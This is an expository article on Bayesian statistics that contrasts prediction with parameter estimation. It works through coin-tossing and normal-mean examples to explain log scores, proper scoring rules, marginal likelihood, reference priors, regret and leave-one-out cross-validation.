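# Prediction and parametric estimation as goals of Bayesian inference, and the scoring rules that serve them

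## What are prediction and parametric estimation in Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference uses probability distributions to describe unknown quantities and updates those distributions with Bayes' rule when data arrive. Some of these unknowns are parameters of a statistical model, such as the bias of a coin or the average effect of a drug, which are seldom observed directly. Parametric estimation means learning their values. Other unknowns are future data, such as the next toss or the next patient's recovery, and prediction means forecasting them. Gelman (2008) includes both goals by defining Bayesian inference as producing the joint distribution of parameters and unobserved data, conditional on the observed data.

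Statisticians compare models or forecasters using scoring rules, which turn a probabilistic forecast and the actual outcome into a number. This score is clearly relevant to prediction, but it is harder to say whether, and in which version, it is also relevant to estimation. An example with one coin shows the difficulty.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$ on every toss, and the tosses are independent given $\theta$. Then $\theta$ is a *parameter*, an unobserved quantity that determines the probability distribution of the data. Before the first toss, someone who knows nothing about the coin might spread their belief evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. This distribution is their *prior*, with density $p(\theta) = 1$.

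A coin with probability $\theta$ of heads is tossed ten times and gives seven heads. Any particular sequence with seven heads and three tails has probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. This expression is called the *likelihood* when we hold the data fixed and let $\theta$ vary. It peaks at $\theta = 0.7$, but it is not a probability distribution for $\theta$, since the area under it is far less than one.

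Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives a probability for the data that no longer mentions $\theta$:

$$p(y) = \int_0^1 \theta^7(1-\theta)^3 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{1320}.$$

The same calculation works for every possible sequence of ten tosses, and the resulting probabilities form the *prior predictive* distribution. Its value at the observed sequence, here 1/1320, is the *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence. Seven heads can occur in 120 orders, so the prior predictive probability of seven heads in any order is 120/1320, or 1/11. Every other count from zero to ten also has probability 1/11.

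Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and divides by the marginal likelihood. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution for $\theta$ once the data are in:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = 1320\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3.$$

This is the distribution Beta(8, 4). Beta($a$, $b$) is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each head adds one to $a$ while each tail adds one to $b$.

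Averaging the likelihood of new data over the posterior gives the *posterior predictive* distribution. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) treats this distribution as central to Bayesian prediction. For one more toss, the likelihood of heads is $\theta$, so the predictive probability of heads is the posterior mean, 8/12 or about 0.667.

### Two questions about the same coin

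The estimation question is what the coin's bias is. A full answer is the posterior distribution, and Nuclear TALENT's *Data, models, and predictions*, a physics course text, defines Bayesian parameter estimation as working out that distribution. People often want a shorter answer, such as the posterior's mean (0.667), its peak (0.7), or an interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability (roughly 0.39 to 0.89). They can also report the probability that the coin favours heads, which is 0.89.

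The prediction question is what the next tosses will be. The next toss is heads with probability 2/3. The next two are both heads with probability 8/12 × 9/13, or about 0.46. This is slightly more than 2/3 squared because a head on the first of the two would be further evidence of a high $\theta$.

Prediction and estimation are different questions, even though both answers come from Beta(8, 4), and more data make the difference clear. The posterior for $\theta$ has a standard deviation of about 0.13 after ten tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is about 0.014, and the estimation question is close to settled. The next toss is still heads with probability 0.70 and tails with probability 0.30, and knowing $\theta$ exactly would not make it more predictable.

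A good estimate does not always give a good forecast either. *Bayesian statistics*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, poses the coin problem with a goalkeeper's saves in place of heads. It contrasts the predictive distribution with an "estimative" shortcut that treats the parameter as known. After seven heads in ten tosses, the shortcut does little harm, since it gives a probability of 0.7 that the next toss is heads and the posterior predictive gives 0.667. After ten heads in ten, the shortcut gives a probability of 1, while the posterior predictive gives 11/12.

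The two goals also rest on different assumptions. Clarke and Yao, who consider prediction the more fundamental aim, describe the estimation view as assuming that the unknown quantity is well defined and physically meaningful, and that it matters whether or not anyone uses it to predict. A coin's bias fits that description fairly well, but a weight deep inside a neural network mostly doesn't.

### One calculus or two

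Probability theory applies the same rules to parameters and future observations. Yao (2024), in *Bayesian prediction and the likelihood principle*, notes that a Bayesian can treat both as random variables and condition them on what is known. Frequentist statistics defines probability through repeated sampling, so it treats a parameter as a fixed number with no distribution and a future observation as random. The University of Oslo's *Introduction to prediction and something about the iid model* (2016) follows this distinction, using "estimation" only for fixed unknown quantities in a population and "prediction" for the future outcome of a random variable.

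Unbiasedness also has different definitions for estimates and predictions, and these can lead to quite different answers. An estimate is unbiased if, for every value of $\theta$, its average over repeated data sets equals $\theta$. A prediction is unbiased if, for every value of $\theta$, its average equals the average of the quantity it predicts, which also varies from one repetition to the next.

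Suppose the heights of mothers and their adult daughters both average 160 cm, with equal spread and a correlation of one half, and a particular mother is 170 cm tall. The best linear prediction of her daughter's height is 165 cm, and it is unbiased as a prediction. If we instead treat the daughter's height as a fixed parameter and the mother's height as noisy data about it, the linear estimate that is unbiased in the frequentist sense is 180 cm, because daughters who are 180 cm tall have mothers who average 170 cm. This is a poor guess of the daughter's height. A sensible frequentist would avoid it by classing her height as something to predict, but the example shows how much the answer can depend on that classification. A Bayesian who uses the population of daughters as the prior gets a posterior mean of 165 cm under either classification.

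Yao points out a limit to the Bayesian symmetry, though. Prediction requires deciding what would count as a repetition of the experiment, while estimation does not. Suppose one person planned to toss the coin ten times and saw seven heads, while another planned to stop at the seventh head and needed ten tosses. Their likelihoods are proportional, so both arrive at the same posterior, Beta(8, 4). But the first would repeat the experiment by counting heads in ten tosses, and the second by counting tosses until the seventh head. Their prior predictive probabilities for what they saw also differ, at 1/11 and 7/110. This difference carries no information about the coin, because the two numbers are probabilities over different sets of possible outcomes.

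### Scoring a forecast

The *log score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that it gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A forecast of 2/3 for heads scores −0.41 nats if the coin lands heads and −1.10 if it lands tails. *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) describes the log score as by far the most common choice for assessing Bayesian predictions. The forecasting site Metaculus uses it to rate its users, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). That review also notes that some work treats scores as rewards to maximise, but most recent work treats them as penalties to minimise. The negative of the log score is the *log loss*.

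A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write $S(P, Q)$ for the expected score of a forecast $P$ when the outcome follows the distribution $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q, Q) \ge S(P, Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$.

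The log score is strictly proper. The *linear score*, which equals the probability given to the actual outcome, is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. The table shows the score that a person who believes in a 2/3 chance of heads should expect from each rule, depending on what they report.

| Reported probability of heads | Expected log score (nats) | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|
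| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2/3 (honest) | −0.637 | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | −0.838 | 0.633 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.667 |

Under the linear score, a forecaster does best on average by claiming certainty. Under the log score, understating or exaggerating one's confidence lowers the average score, and the penalty for being certain of an outcome that doesn't occur is infinite. An exaggerated forecast can still win on a single toss: if the coin lands heads, someone who exaggerated by reporting 0.9 scores better than the honest forecaster. Propriety also doesn't guarantee that the forecaster's belief was accurate. Other scoring rules are strictly proper too, but among them only the log score depends solely on the probability assigned to the event that occurred.

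### Scoring a claim about a parameter

In principle, a distribution for $\theta$ can be scored like any other forecast. If the manufacturer told us it had built the coin with $\theta = 0.7$, the log score of the posterior would be the logarithm of its density there, $\ln 2.94$ or 1.08 nats. The uniform prior would score zero. But we usually can't compute this score, because we don't know the true value of $\theta$ for a real coin, or of most other things people estimate.

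Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones*, treat whether the target can be observed as the main practical difference between prediction and parametric estimation. Their ten criteria for judging Bayesian models include predictive performance and parameter recoverability, meaning how well a model can get back the true value of a quantity from data. They remark that prediction would be just a special case of recoverability if its target were not observable. Researchers can check a forecast against real data, but to check recovery directly they usually have to simulate data from a value they chose themselves, so the result is only as relevant as the simulation is realistic.

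With real data, we can't observe $\theta$, so we test a claim about it indirectly, through the data it leads us to expect. Suppose one person thinks the coin favours tails and spreads their prior evenly below one half, while another thinks it favours heads and spreads theirs evenly above. Each prior implies a prior predictive distribution for the ten tosses. The sequence with seven heads is 7.8 times as probable under the second as under the first, a difference of 2.06 nats in log score. This difference is evidence about the bias, provided both people have the rest of the model right. If the coin's bias drifted from toss to toss, there would be no single bias to estimate.

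### Which score for which goal

We can therefore use the same score both before and after fitting a model. The score of the forecast made before seeing any data is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison* (2015) uses this identity to interpret classical Bayesian model comparison as a comparison of predictions. After fitting, we can use the score to evaluate the posterior predictive distribution on data not used for fitting.

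For Bürkner and colleagues, the first question about a model is whether its user wants an observable quantity or a latent one. If the target is observable, as in most machine learning, predictive performance is central, and a model may be useful even if the data provide no information about many of its parameters. If the target is latent, recoverability is central and predictive performance serves as a proxy for it. They trust this proxy only when comparing models that already have the right causal structure. They also observe that researchers who test scientific theories seem to favour prior predictive performance, while almost all machine learning relies on posterior predictive performance.

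This describes habits, which don't exactly match the distinction between estimation and prediction, because testing a theory often means comparing whole models rather than finding a parameter's value inside one of them. The dispute over the coin involved both tasks.

The distinction between the scores is also less sharp than their names suggest. Bürkner and colleagues note that for a complex model, training on one or two observations gives nearly the same predictions as training on none, though only the latter counts as "prior". The scores also usually differ in how they treat the data. The usual prior predictive score is *joint*, meaning it rates the forecast of all the data together, while the usual posterior predictive score is *pointwise*, meaning it rates each observation separately and adds up the results. For the ten tosses, the joint prior predictive score is −7.19 nats. Scored pointwise,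 the same prior gives each toss a probability of one half, for a total of −6.93, so two people can disagree about a score even if they agree on when to apply it.

Some statisticians would drop the prior predictive score altogether. *The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) argues that it can give meaningless results, especially when the prior was never meant to describe realistically how data arise, and that posterior predictive comparison is the robust option. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) leaves the prior density out of its measure of predictive accuracy, but acknowledges that the prior may matter in assessing a model in other ways. Both positions are easiest to accept when the goal is prediction. Someone who wants to know $\theta$ may reasonably care how well a claim about $\theta$ predicted the data before it was updated on them.

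That suggests that the log score of the prior predictive suits estimation and the log score of the posterior predictive suits prediction, but this claim needs testing.

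## What does the log score of the prior predictive say about a parameter?

Each value of $\theta$ is a hypothesis about how the data arise and implies its own forecast. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, the log score of $\theta = 0.7$ is −6.11 nats and that of $\theta = 0.5$ is −6.93. These scores are log-likelihoods, and the data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood.

Write $f(x \mid \theta)$ for the likelihood of data $x$, $\pi(\theta)$ for the prior density, $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ for the posterior density and $m(x)$ for the marginal likelihood, with natural logarithms throughout. When we compare two values of $\theta$, the marginal likelihood cancels and Bayes' rule becomes

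$$\log\frac{\pi(\theta_1\mid x)}{\pi(\theta_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(\theta_1)}{\pi(\theta_2)} = \log f(x\mid\theta_1) - \log f(x\mid\theta_2).$$

The left side is the change in the log odds between the two values, and the right side is the difference between their log scores. In the coin example the difference is 0.82 nats, so the ten tosses multiply the odds of 0.7 against 0.5 by 2.28. Each head adds 0.34 nats to this difference and each tail subtracts 0.51. Anyone who keeps a running log score for every $\theta$ can get the posterior by exponentiating the totals, multiplying by the prior and rescaling the result to integrate to one.

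A textbook section, *3.11 Reference posterior distributions*, traces this reading of the likelihood to I. J. Good, who in 1950 treated the log-likelihood ratio as the information that an observation provides for one hypothesis against another. In 1951, Kullback and Leibler averaged that ratio over the data expected under the first hypothesis. Their average, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is never negative and measures how much the true distribution's log score exceeds another forecast's on average.

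The prior predictive is needed when a hypothesis covers many values of $\theta$. "The coin favours heads" implies no particular forecast until we say how belief is spread over the values above one half. In the dispute over the coin, one person spread their belief evenly over the values above one half and the other over the values below it. Their log scores differed by 2.06 nats, which favoured heads by a factor of 7.8. With even prior odds, the probability that the coin favours heads is therefore 7.8/8.8, or 0.89, the same as under the posterior Beta(8, 4). So comparing two prior predictive scores is the same calculation as estimating which half $\theta$ lies in.

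*Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) presents the update as a compromise. Among all distributions for $\theta$, the posterior minimises the sum of its average log loss on the observed data and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The minimum is $-\log m(x)$. For the coin, the posterior's average log loss is 6.55 nats and its divergence from the uniform prior is 0.64 nats. Their sum is 7.19 nats, which equals the prior predictive's log loss on the ten tosses.

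### Regret and the growth of the posterior

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives an identity that holds for every value of $\theta$, true or false:

$$\log m(x) = \log f(x\mid\theta) + \log\pi(\theta) - \log\pi(\theta\mid x).$$

Although $\theta$ appears three times on the right side, the value of that side doesn't depend on it. Under the uniform prior, $\log\pi(\theta)$ is zero, so the log-likelihood and the log posterior density differ by the same amount at every value of $\theta$.

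| $\theta$ | Log-likelihood | Log posterior density | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −11.94 | −4.75 | −7.19 |
| 0.4 | −7.95 | −0.76 | −7.19 |
| 0.7 | −6.11 | 1.08 | −7.19 |
| 0.9 | −7.65 | −0.46 | −7.19 |

Now let $\theta^*$ be the true value. The *regret* of a forecast is how much worse it scores than the forecast of someone who knows $\theta^*$. For the prior predictive, the identity gives

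$$\log f(x\mid\theta^*) - \log m(x) = \log\pi(\theta^*\mid x) - \log\pi(\theta^*).$$

The left side concerns prediction and is the log score the forecaster lost by not knowing the parameter. The right side is the log of the factor by which the density at the true parameter value grew from prior to posterior, so it concerns estimation. For a coin with $\theta^* = 0.7$, both sides equal 1.08 nats, the amount by which the posterior's log score exceeded the uniform prior's.

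A large regret therefore means that the prior predictive forecast the data much worse than the true parameter would have, and that the data greatly raised the density at the true parameter. Regret can also be negative. If the manufacturer had built the coin with $\theta^* = 0.4$, seven heads in ten would have been misleading data. The density at 0.4 would have fallen from 1 to 0.47, and the prior predictive would have beaten the forecast of someone who knew the truth by 0.76 nats. This can happen in a single run but not on average over data from $\theta^*$, because the average regret is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

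### What an experiment teaches

Before the experiment we know neither the data nor $\theta^*$, so we can average the regret over both, drawing $\theta$ from the prior and then $x$ from the likelihood:

$$\int \pi(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{f(x\mid\theta)}{m(x)}\right]d\theta \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\int \pi(\theta\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(\theta\mid x)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta\right].$$

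Both sides equal the *mutual information* between $\theta$ and the data. The left side measures how much knowing the parameter would improve the forecast of the data, and the right side measures how far the data are expected to move belief about the parameter. Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision.

For the coin with a uniform prior, one toss gives an expected 0.19 nats of information about $\theta$, and ten tosses give 0.85. The actual gain depends on the result, ranging from 0.56 nats after five heads in ten to 1.49 after ten heads in ten. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) collects the general properties behind these figures. More data never lower the expected information, but each further observation adds no more than the one before, which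 is why ten tosses give less than ten times as much as one. The measure is also the same under any one-to-one change of parameter, so we can describe the coin by its probability of heads or by its odds.

They also prove that if the observations are independent given $\theta$, a sample can't carry more information about a future observation than about $\theta$, because it informs prediction only through $\theta$. For example, the ten tosses that give 0.85 nats about the bias give only 0.15 about the eleventh toss, though knowing the bias exactly would give only 0.19. Because the two quantities differ, the experiment that gives the most information about $\theta$ need not be the one that helps most with prediction. When observations depend on each other directly, estimation and prediction can conflict. In the correlated normal models that Ebrahimi and colleagues study, stronger correlation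 lowers the information about the mean and raises the information about the next observation.

### How regret grows with the sample

For large samples there is a general formula for the expected regret at a fixed true value. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that it grows as half the number of parameters times $\log n$, plus a constant. Sweeting, Datta and Ghosh (2006), in *Nonsubjective priors via predictive relative entropy regret*, give the constant as well:

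$$\mathbb{E}_{x\mid\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{f(x\mid\theta)}{m(x)}\right] = \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac12\log\det I(\theta) - \log\pi(\theta) + o(1).$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of independent observations, and $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. The $\pi$ inside the first logarithm is the number 3.14…, not the prior. $I(\theta)$ is the *Fisher information* matrix for one observation, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes as $\theta$ changes.

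Each term comes from the identity that regret is the log posterior density at the true value minus the log prior density there. In a large sample the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting value, with covariance $I(\theta)^{-1}/n$. So we only need the average log density of that normal distribution at the true value.

The $\log n$ term appears because the posterior's width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction, so its height grows like $\sqrt{n}$ for each parameter. Quadrupling the data adds 0.69 nats of regret per parameter. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) describes this term as the extra loss from not knowing $\theta$. The regret per observation falls towards zero at a rate of $(\log n)/n$.

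The $2\pi$ comes from the normalising constant of the normal distribution. The $e$ appears because the truth usually lies away from the posterior's peak, where the log density is lower by half a nat per parameter on average. The $e$ drops out if we measure regret against the value of $\theta$ that fits best in hindsight, as *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) does. The Fisher information term raises the regret where each observation is more informative, because the posterior has a higher peak there.

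The last term, $-\log\pi(\theta)$, is a penalty for giving the true parameter value a low prior density. Halving that density increases the penalty by 0.69 nats, regardless of how much data there is.

The formula requires a smooth model, a positive prior density at the truth, and a parameter that the data can identify. It can also be inaccurate in small samples. Averaged over the uniform prior, it gives 0.73 nats for the information in ten coin tosses, while the exact figure is 0.85. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (2014) extends the analysis to observations that are not independent. The paper justifies the goal of small regret in terms of forecasting, because a Bayesian mixture with small regret predicts and compresses data nearly as well as the true source would.

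### Priors that maximise the information

Someone who wants the data to dominate the conclusions could choose the prior under which the experiment is expected to teach the most. Bernardo proposed this in 1979, and statisticians call the result a *reference prior*. Averaging the large-sample formula over a prior shows what the choice involves:

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \log C - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_J), \qquad \pi_J(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}}{C},$$

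where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $C$ is the constant that makes $\pi_J$ integrate to one. Only the last term depends on the prior, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi_J$. This is *Jeffreys' prior*, which Harold Jeffreys had proposed because it gives equivalent answers however we parameterise the model. For the coin it is Beta(½, ½), which favours biases near 0 and 1, and it makes the expected information about 0.14 nats higher than the uniform prior does.

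Bernardo imagined repeating the experiment without end, and maximised the information gained in that limit rather than from the experiment at hand. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains that we would know $\theta$ exactly after endless repetitions, so the information gained is whatever the prior was missing. *Objective Priors* (2011), a review, notes that for a fixed sample size the prior that maximises the information may put all its probability on a finite set of points, which nobody would want as a neutral starting point.

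For a continuous parameter this missing information is infinite, and much of the original argument was heuristic. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) made the argument rigorous and gave a formula for models with a single parameter. The formula starts from almost any convenient prior and takes the average log posterior density at $\theta$ after $k$ repetitions, when $\theta$ is the true value. As $k$ grows, the exponential of this average becomes proportional to the reference prior. This prior gives more density to values that the data would determine more precisely, enough to make the expected regret under the log score the same for every $\theta$.

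This prior has the smallest worst-case regret, because its regret is even across values of $\theta$ and any prior that does better at some values does worse at others. It is still an odd choice for forecasting, since of all priors it also has the highest expected regret when we average over the prior itself. Sweeting and colleagues describe reference priors as solutions to a game of this kind, in which nature picks the least favourable distribution for $\theta$.

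With several parameters, the prior Bernardo recommends depends on which of them the analyst cares about, and it may not be Jeffreys' prior. The method also depends on having a lot of data. The statistician Simpson objected in 2017 that the large-sample argument often fails for the data observed, and that reference priors are then too diffuse and can produce nonsensical estimates.

Many reference priors are *improper*, meaning that they don't integrate to one. The reference prior for a normal mean, for example, is flat over the whole line. Such a prior may still give a usable posterior, but it has no normalised prior predictive to score. It can also work badly for estimation. Berger and colleagues cite a model from Fraser, Monette and Ng in which $\theta$ is a positive whole number and the observation $x$ is equally likely to be $\theta/2$ rounded down, $2\theta$ or $2\theta + 1$. A flat prior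 over the whole numbers gives posterior probability 2/3 to the set $\{2x, 2x+1\}$, but that set contains the true $\theta$ only a third of the time, whatever its value. Berger and colleagues exclude priors like this flat one by requiring the posterior to be close, on average over the data, to the posteriors from proper priors on ever larger ranges. A prior proportional to $1/\theta$ meets this requirement.

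### Two priors and nearly the same posterior

Suppose we take 100 independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and the true mean is 1. One analyst uses the prior $N(0, 1)$, and another uses the much vaguer $N(0, 100^2)$, where the second number in each bracket is the variance. For a prior $N(\mu, \tau^2)$ the expected regret is exactly

$$\frac12\left[\log(1+n\tau^2) - \frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2} + \frac{n(\theta-\mu)^2}{1+n\tau^2}\right].$$

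This comes to 2.31 nats for the first analyst and 6.41 for the second. The large-sample formula gives 2.30 and 6.41.

The second analyst's forecast therefore scores 4.10 nats worse on average, or a factor of 60 in marginal likelihood. The two analysts' posteriors are almost identical, though. If the sample mean is exactly 1, the first analyst's posterior has mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.0995, and the second's has mean 1.000 and standard deviation 0.1000.

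The gap of 4.10 nats comes almost entirely from the last term of the formula. At $\theta = 1$, the first prior has a density of 0.242 and the second a density of 0.004, and the log of their ratio is 4.10. The other terms are the same for both analysts, so they cancel. In a large sample, then, the difference between two prior predictive scores is close to the difference between the log scores the two priors would receive as forecasts of $\theta$ if we could observe it. We can therefore use the marginal likelihood to approximate that comparison even though we usually can't observe $\theta$.

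This strong link to estimation concerns the prior. We cannot tell from the score which analyst ended up with the better posterior. A third analyst, who starts out confident that $\theta$ is about 0.7, illustrates the difference.

| Prior | Expected regret (nats) | Average log posterior density at the truth | Posterior 95% interval if the sample mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$ | 2.31 | 0.89 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
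| $N(0, 100^2)$ | 6.41 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| $N(0.7, 0.1^2)$ | 2.35 | −0.77 | 0.71 to 0.99 |

The third analyst's forecast scores about 4 nats better than the vague one and nearly matches the first, but the third analyst's posterior is the worst of the three by a wide margin, and its 95% interval misses the true value. The forecast scored well because the prior $N(0.7, 0.1^2)$ was a much better guess than the vague prior, which spread its probability over hundreds of units. But it was also so narrow that 100 measurements moved the posterior mean only halfway from 0.7 to the sample mean. The vague prior was a poor guess, but it did not distort the posterior once the data arrived.

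So the log score of the prior predictive compares hypotheses, with the prior counted as part of each hypothesis, and doesn't rank posteriors by how well they locate $\theta$. Jacob and colleagues use the marginal likelihood to score candidate distributions for a parameter. They recommend choosing the candidate with the highest predictive score when prediction is the only interest. They warn that this can go wrong when the parameter itself is of interest, because in a misspecified model built from several parts, the same symbol may mean different things in different parts.

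When the competing hypothesis is clearly false, the choice of prior matters much less, because the false hypothesis's disadvantage grows in proportion to $n$ while regret grows only with $\log n$. Over the 100 measurements, the fixed value $\theta = 0$ scores on average 50 nats worse than the truth. The first analyst's forecast beats it by about 47.7 nats and the second's by about 43.6. The gap of about 4 nats between the analysts can change which hypothesis scores better only when the hypotheses' scores differ by less than that, as they often do in choosing between models under vague priors.

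### Is sensitivity to the prior a fault?

Statisticians disagree about whether the second analyst should have lost those 4.10 nats. Simpson, who wrote *The prior can generally only be understood* with Gelman and Michael Betancourt, explains in a post about the paper that they object because the marginal likelihood averages over the whole prior, so it depends even on regions that the analyst would dismiss as silly. $N(0, 100^2)$ gives a 92% probability to values more than 10 units from zero, but an analyst may choose it without believing this, only because 100 measurements will overwhelm it.

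Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show the same effect in a simulated regression. They generated 100 observations from a straight line and fitted the correct model with different priors on the slope. Raising the prior variance from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered the log marginal likelihood from −155.57 to −160.81, below that of a model with no slope. They also trained the same model on 90 of the observations, scored it on the other ten, and scaled the score up to 100 observations. The scores under the two priors were then −149.27 and −149.35, so the choice of prior made almost no difference.

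Defenders of Bayes factors, which are ratios of marginal likelihoods, accept these calculations but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a score that depends on the prior depends on what the model predicted, as any fair test should. Suppose one person says that a coin has two heads, another has a uniform prior on its bias, and the coin lands heads twenty times in a row. The first person had given this result a probability of 1, and the second had given it 1/21. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are now 1 and 21/22, which are hard to tell apart. If we compared them only on forecasts made after training, we would largely ignore that the first person had predicted the twenty heads.

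This argument seems right about the two-headed coin, where the first person sincerely made a risky claim about $\theta$, but it is much less convincing for a prior that an analyst chose out of habit. Some defenders agree, and regard a Bayes factor computed with default priors on the parameter of interest as close to pointless. They would put real knowledge into the prior, whereas Gelman and his co-authors would change the score and compare posterior predictive distributions. Part of the disagreement is about what a prior is for. The log score is a fair test of a prior that states what someone believes about $\theta$. If the prior is only a starting point for the posterior, the score mostly measures a convention, and someone estimating $\theta$ within a single model doesn't need it.

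Fong and Holmes suggest dividing the score. The analyst trains the model on some of the data, perhaps a tenth or a half, and scores it on the rest. The score on the early data can be reported separately as an assessment of the prior. A small training set may be enough, since in the example with 100 normal measurements, the forecasts of the first measurement account for 3.76 nats of the 4.10-nat difference between the two analysts' scores.

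## What does the log score of the posterior predictive say about future data?

The log score of the prior predictive evaluates a single forecast of the whole data set, and the prior matters most in forecasting the first few observations. Someone who already has the data and wants to predict what comes next needs to know how good the forecast is now, and has little use for a score on those early forecasts.

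Let $x$ be the data so far and $g$ the true distribution of a new observation $\tilde y$. The *expected log predictive density* of a fitted model is the average log score that its posterior predictive would get on new observations:

$$\text{elpd} = \int g(\tilde y)\,\log p(\tilde y\mid x)\,d\tilde y, \qquad p(\tilde y\mid x)=\int f(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta.$$

After seven heads in ten tosses, the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If the coin's true bias is 0.7, the expected log predictive density is $0.7\ln\frac23+0.3\ln\frac13$, or −0.613 nats. Someone who knew the bias would expect a score of −0.611 nats.

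This score depends on the parameter $\theta$ only through the forecast, so we never need to observe $\theta$. For this reason, Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, prefer to define prediction in terms of future data $\tilde y$ rather than $\theta$.

### Estimating the score before the future arrives

We don't know $g$, so we must estimate the expected log predictive density from data. Scoring the model on the same data used to fit it gives too high an estimate, because the posterior has already moved towards each observation. For 100 measurements from a normal distribution with known variance, and a flat prior on the mean, the formulas in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* imply that the estimate of the total score is too high by 0.99 nats on average.

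*Leave-one-out cross-validation* avoids the problem. We remove one observation, compute the posterior from the other $n-1$, and record the log of the density that the resulting forecast gives to the observation we removed. Then we put it back, do the same for every other observation, and add up the scores:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i\mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ means all the data except $x_i$. For the ten tosses there are only two cases to work out. If we remove a head, six heads and three tails remain, and the forecast for heads is 7/11. If we remove a tail, seven heads and two tails remain, and the forecast for tails is 3/11. The total is $7\ln\frac{7}{11}+3\ln\frac{3}{11}$, which is −7.06 nats, or −0.706 per toss.

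That is noticeably below −0.613, but ten tosses are too few for a precise estimate. The spread of the ten scores implies a standard error of about 0.13 per toss. The method is also slightly biased, because each forecast uses one observation fewer than the model we will use. In the example with 100 measurements, this bias lowers the total by only 0.005 nats on average, while the standard error of the total is about 7 nats.

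Much of this noise cancels when we compare two models on the same observations. *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* takes the difference between the models' scores on each removed part of the data and uses the spread of those differences to estimate the probability that one model predicts better. The main difficulty is computation, because leaving out each observation in turn requires $n$ posteriors. Analysts often remove larger blocks instead, or reweight draws from a single fit, though reweighting fails when a few draws get nearly all the weight.

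### Why average over the posterior?

A simpler forecast would choose the best estimate of $\theta$ and treat it as the truth. In 1975 Aitchison proved that if the model is correct and $\theta$ comes from the prior, no forecast has a smaller expected regret than the posterior predictive. Clarke and Yao give a short proof. Write $f_\theta$ for the distribution of the next observation when the parameter is $\theta$, $p_x$ for the posterior predictive, and $q$ for any other forecast. Then

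$$\int \pi(\theta\mid x)\,\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta,q)\,d\theta=\int \pi(\theta\mid x)\,\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta,p_x)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(p_x,q).$$

The left side is the expected regret of $q$, given the data. Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=p_x$, so it is what we expect to lose by using a forecast other than $p_x$. For the coin, we expect to lose 0.0026 nats on the next toss if we plug in the best-fitting value of 0.7. After ten heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting value is 1, and the expected loss from plugging it in is infinite. Plugging in the posterior mean loses nothing on a single toss, because it gives the same forecast as the posterior predictive, but we do expect a loss when we forecast several tosses jointly.

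For $n$ normal measurements with variance 1 and sample mean $\bar x$, the plug-in forecast is $N(\bar x,1)$. The flat-prior posterior predictive is $N(\bar x,1+1/n)$, which is wider because it allows for error in $\bar x$. According to George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, Aitchison also showed that the wider forecast has the smaller expected regret whatever the true mean is. The expected regret is $\frac12\ln(1+1/n)$ for the wider forecast and $1/(2n)$ for the plug-in. These are 0.347 and 0.5 nats with one measurement, but 0.00498 and 0.00500 with 100, so the benefit of averaging over the posterior soon becomes tiny in a model this simple.

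With three or more unknown means, we can improve on the flat prior too. Stein had shown that a prior favouring means near a chosen point gives estimates with a smaller expected squared error at every true value. Komaki found that the same prior also gives better forecasts at every true value. George and colleagues explained the parallel with identities that imply the reduction in regret on the next observation is a weighted total of the reductions in estimation error at all levels of precision between $n$ and $n+1$ observations. In this model, a prior that reduces estimation error at all those levels therefore also improves prediction.

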